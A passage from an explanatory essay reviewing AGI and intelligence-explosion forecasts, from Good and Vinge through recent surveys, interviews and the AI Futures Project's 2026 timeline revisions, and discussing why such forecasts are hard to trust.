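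His test protects well against moving the goalposts, which he accuses other sceptics of doing. But it measures how surprised he would have been, and AI could astonish a computer scientist from 2006 without improving itself in a runaway loop. Aaronson also works in theoretical computer science, where AI has advanced unusually fast. In his November post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), he described how Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. This is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. He now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off.

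He also concedes that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself was wrong. Yudkowsky deserves credit for identifying AI as that challenge so early, but this doesn't make his predicted dates any more accurate.

The table marks a prediction "on course" if many current forecasters expect it to come true, and "off course" if its author or later events have undermined it before the deadline.

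| Prediction | About AGI or an explosion? | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | Superhuman AI, which he thought would set off an explosion | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Superhuman AI | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993: the Singularity between 2005 and 2030 | Explosion | Open |
| Singularity Institute, about 2001: its AI passes people by 2020 | Both | Failed |
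| Kurzweil, 1999: human-level AI by 2029 | AGI | On course |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the Singularity in 2045 | A merger of people and machines, with self-improvement | Open |
| Aaronson, 2008: human-level AI in centuries or millennia | AGI | Off course; he has abandoned it |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011: still wondering in 2100 | Singularity | Open, but its main premise has failed |

More of the enthusiasts' predictions have failed, partly because they named dates that have already passed. A sceptic who says "not this century" will be wrong only if human-level AI arrives before the century ends. But the sceptics' errors may turn out to be much larger. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the Singularity Institute's central guess will have been wrong by about twenty years and Aaronson's by centuries.

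### Twenty-five interviews

Researchers who build AI should know more than outsiders about what it can do next. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people to be interviewed. Twenty-five agreed and were interviewed in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had recently worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits.

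The interviewers found the participants in three ways. Seven had written papers that turned up in searches for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", or had criticised or defended the idea of an intelligence explosion. Eight came from conference workshops on subjects such as AI for science and self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and contacts at an AI safety programme, which also paid for the study. The interviewers asked for people who might disagree, but nearly everyone they found already had some interest in the subject.

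Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet sixteen, including many of the same people, were sceptical about explosive growth for technical reasons. Eleven cited limits on computing power and five cited limits on data. Only two entirely dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

The researchers disagreed most about how clear the path to automated AI research was. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a route through steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a new idea. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce an idea that changes a whole field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance.

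Both groups had reasons for their views. Company researchers had watched earlier objections fail, but they also worked for firms that need to impress investors, and people who believe in AGI are more likely to take such jobs. An academic who talked about an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The company researchers' optimism has held up better so far. One of them expected AI to manage 40-hour tasks by the spring of 2027, after about five more doublings in task length at roughly four months each. METR's measurements reached about that length by November 2026.

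The study's arguments are more useful than its counts. Field and colleagues had one person devise the categories and used Claude to sort many of the answers, and no second person checked the sorting. In their summary, they report that 17 of 25 participants expected companies to keep research-capable AI increasingly to themselves, but in their detailed results, they report that half of the 20 who clearly answered a similar question expected this.

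### The largest survey

The survey organisation AI Impacts has asked much larger groups. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts collected the answers in the autumn of 2023, but the paper did not appear in a journal until October 2025. About 20,000 people were contacted and 15 per cent responded, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which also mentions a 2024 survey but lists its results as still to come.

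One question describes an argument and asks how likely it is to be "broadly correct". The argument is that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", their improvements to AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. "Over a short period (less than 5 years)", this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents choose one of five ranges, from "quite unlikely" (0 to 20 per cent) to "quite likely" (81 to 100 per cent). In each round since 2016, about half or slightly more have given the argument at least an even chance of being correct.

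Respondents gave a lower figure on a separate question, which asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were then asked how likely it is that technological progress will speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports a median answer of 20 per cent, but describes the five-year question just before giving this figure, so a reader could take it as the answer to both. People can, without contradiction, think an explosion is unlikely within two years and as likely as not within five.

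Both questions are about technology in general, not just AI, so a researcher who expects AI to improve explosively while medicine and construction lag behind should answer "unlikely". The survey is therefore a fair measure of whether researchers expect a Singularity that transforms the world, but a poor measure of whether they expect explosive software progress inside a few companies.

The survey's 15 per cent response rate could have biased its results. AI Impacts tried to limit this by paying respondents, sending reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 per cent of people who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. A more representative sample might therefore have given slightly earlier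 dates.

The survey's age is a bigger problem. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, so answers from 2023 are a poor guide to what researchers think at the end of 2026.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Its members publish forecasts often enough that readers can follow how their views change. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past medians for two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. The last row adds a shift of about a year and a half, reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

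| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The older entries are rough. For example, Kokotajlo's entry for 2018 is a guess based on the 30 per cent chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040.

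People have long complained that AGI is always predicted to be the same distance away. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, notes that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", regardless of when they are made. Kokotajlo's forecasts also stayed about the same distance away for a while, though that distance was shorter. He expected AGI in about four and a half years in December 2022 and in about five in January 2026. Lifland's median, by contrast, fell from 39 years away in 2021 to nine in January 2026.

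In July 2025, Lifland moved his date later after correcting errors in the group's model and learning of METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down. In April 2026, he and Kokotajlo both moved their dates earlier because AI was completing longer tasks sooner than they had expected, and because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly and began to use estimates of how much AI was speeding up programmers at AI companies (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

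The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

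Their main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI now multiplies the company's pace of progress by about 1.7. In August, the group's most aggressive model had implied a less than 4 per cent chance of a factor that large by November.

They then estimated when the superhuman researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
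| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the rise in AI's effect on research per point of measured ability | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only the runs of their own model that reach a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last date is later if the model must also match a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, because this rules out some of its fastest runs.

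The five results agree well but are not independent, because most depend on Anthropic's data, much of it unpublished, or on METR's interpretation of that data. If METR has overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, several of the dates will be too early. The group also published quickly, warned of possible errors, and had not established why its earlier model was so far off. That model gave a probability of less than 4 per cent to something that then happened, so it needs repair, and filtering its output to fit the new figure doesn't show that its other assumptions are right.

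According to the post's subtitle, the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027, but most of the methods estimate when AI will be able to do a researcher's work. Forecasting an explosion requires further assumptions about compute and how fast ideas get harder to find. Tom Davidson's simple model, which the group also cites, predicts superintelligence in about a year only if software alone can sustain runaway progress.

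### Other early dates

The forecasting group Sentinel has also moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI within two to three years. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) quotes him as "updating nearer and nearer". He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

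Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than half, provisionally 65 per cent (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. He has kept to roughly the same date for fifteen years, while other people's dates have moved towards his. Commercial motive is a weaker objection to his forecast than to most because, although he and Hassabis work for a company that benefits when people think AGI is close, he chose the date long before DeepMind had anything to sell.

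### Forecasters who expect it later

Some forecasters still expect a longer wait, and their reasons differ:

- Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, argued in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. Smith summarises his case. AI can automate only short pieces of research, further gains in ability will speed research up by less and less, faster progress will require exponentially more money and compute, and progress had not yet accelerated.
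- The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but they calculate that each unit of it costs more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.
- Ege Erdil, who helped estimate the returns to software research, made *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* in April 2025. He expected the full automation of remote work around 2045. He doubted that software could run far ahead of computing power, and thought that benchmarks leave out many abilities that real jobs require.
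- Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered Anthropic's 2025 prediction that "powerful AI", able to outdo Nobel laureates in most fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6 per cent.

METR's November report weakens Naam's last point, but his others still hold. Garicano and Imas have the best answer to that report. A company can double its pace by spending far more, but it can't keep doing so forever. The rising cost they describe would matter less if AI did the research itself and the price of running it kept falling.

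Redwood Research's forecast comes due in a few months. In November, none of the models that Epoch AI tested met its standard for an employee on any task. To fulfill the forecast, Anthropic would need an enormous improvement or a much stronger model that it has not released. Even if Anthropic falls short, AGI could still arrive in 2028.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks Naam and others underestimate how suddenly things can change. Smith quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. In both fields, he says, AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. This is convincing for tasks such as making a training script faster, but less so for choosing which major experiment to run, because a check that takes three months and a large share of a company's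 computers can't be repeated thousands of times.

### What limits the forecasts

Small differences in definition can move a date by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later, in 2116, even though every job consists of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), explains part of the gap by separating what AI can do from how widely people use it. But the survey's question about labour was also about what machines could do, so much of the gap probably comes from respondents picturing different things when they read "task" and "occupation".

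The format in which people answer also affects their estimates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes an earlier survey in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 per cent. Those who answered as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, gave a figure of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The exact number someone gives for an unfamiliar event therefore doesn't deserve much weight.

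Forecasters can make a question less vague by tying it to something measurable. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance that the rate of AI progress would more than triple if AI had matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. That question separates AGI-like ability from the acceleration that might follow, but 18 people are too few to represent the field.

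Forecasts also influence each other, so surveys, prediction markets and models are only partly independent. Forecasters read the same test results and each other's posts, and people who trade in prediction markets read the surveys. By November 2026, a single report from METR could move many forecasts in the same week. Sarma and colleagues regard the shift to earlier dates across all three methods as stronger evidence because they consider the methods independent. The RAND report itself shows how hard independence is to achieve, because its authors had language models from three companies write most of the first draft.

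Forecasters can have motives to favor early or late dates. An AI company can use an early date to attract investors and staff, while an established expert may not want to admit that a machine will soon do their job. The AI Futures Project sells no AI, but it wants companies to pause, and an early date makes that request more urgent. These motives are reasons to check the arguments, but they can't show which forecast is wrong.

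Forecasters of ordinary events can look up how often similar things have happened. Nobody has built AGI, so a forecast of it depends heavily on what counts as a similar case. After n failed attempts, one simple rule for someone who starts with no idea of the odds puts the chance of success within the next m attempts at m/(n + m + 1). Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year counts as one attempt, n is 70 and the chance of success in the next three years is 3/74, or about 4 per cent.

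But a year of research in 2026 involves far more money, people and computing power than a year in 1960. If each attempt is instead a fixed amount of research, and as much research is done in the next three years as in the previous seventy, then m equals n and the chance is almost 50 per cent. Neither calculation uses information about what today's AI can do. The rule is useful mainly as a warning against saying that history alone makes AGI in the next few years either very unlikely or very likely.

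A record of correct predictions about similar events would make these forecasts easier to trust, but Sarma and colleagues note that the field has almost no resolved forecasts to learn from. Several forecasts can be checked soon. The deadline for Anthropic's prediction is early 2027, and the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before the end of that year. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI and the end of Vinge's window follow by 2030. An AI that could replace the best human researchers would settle much of the argument about AGI, but people would have to watch several of its successors arrive before they knew whether they were seeing an intelligence explosion.
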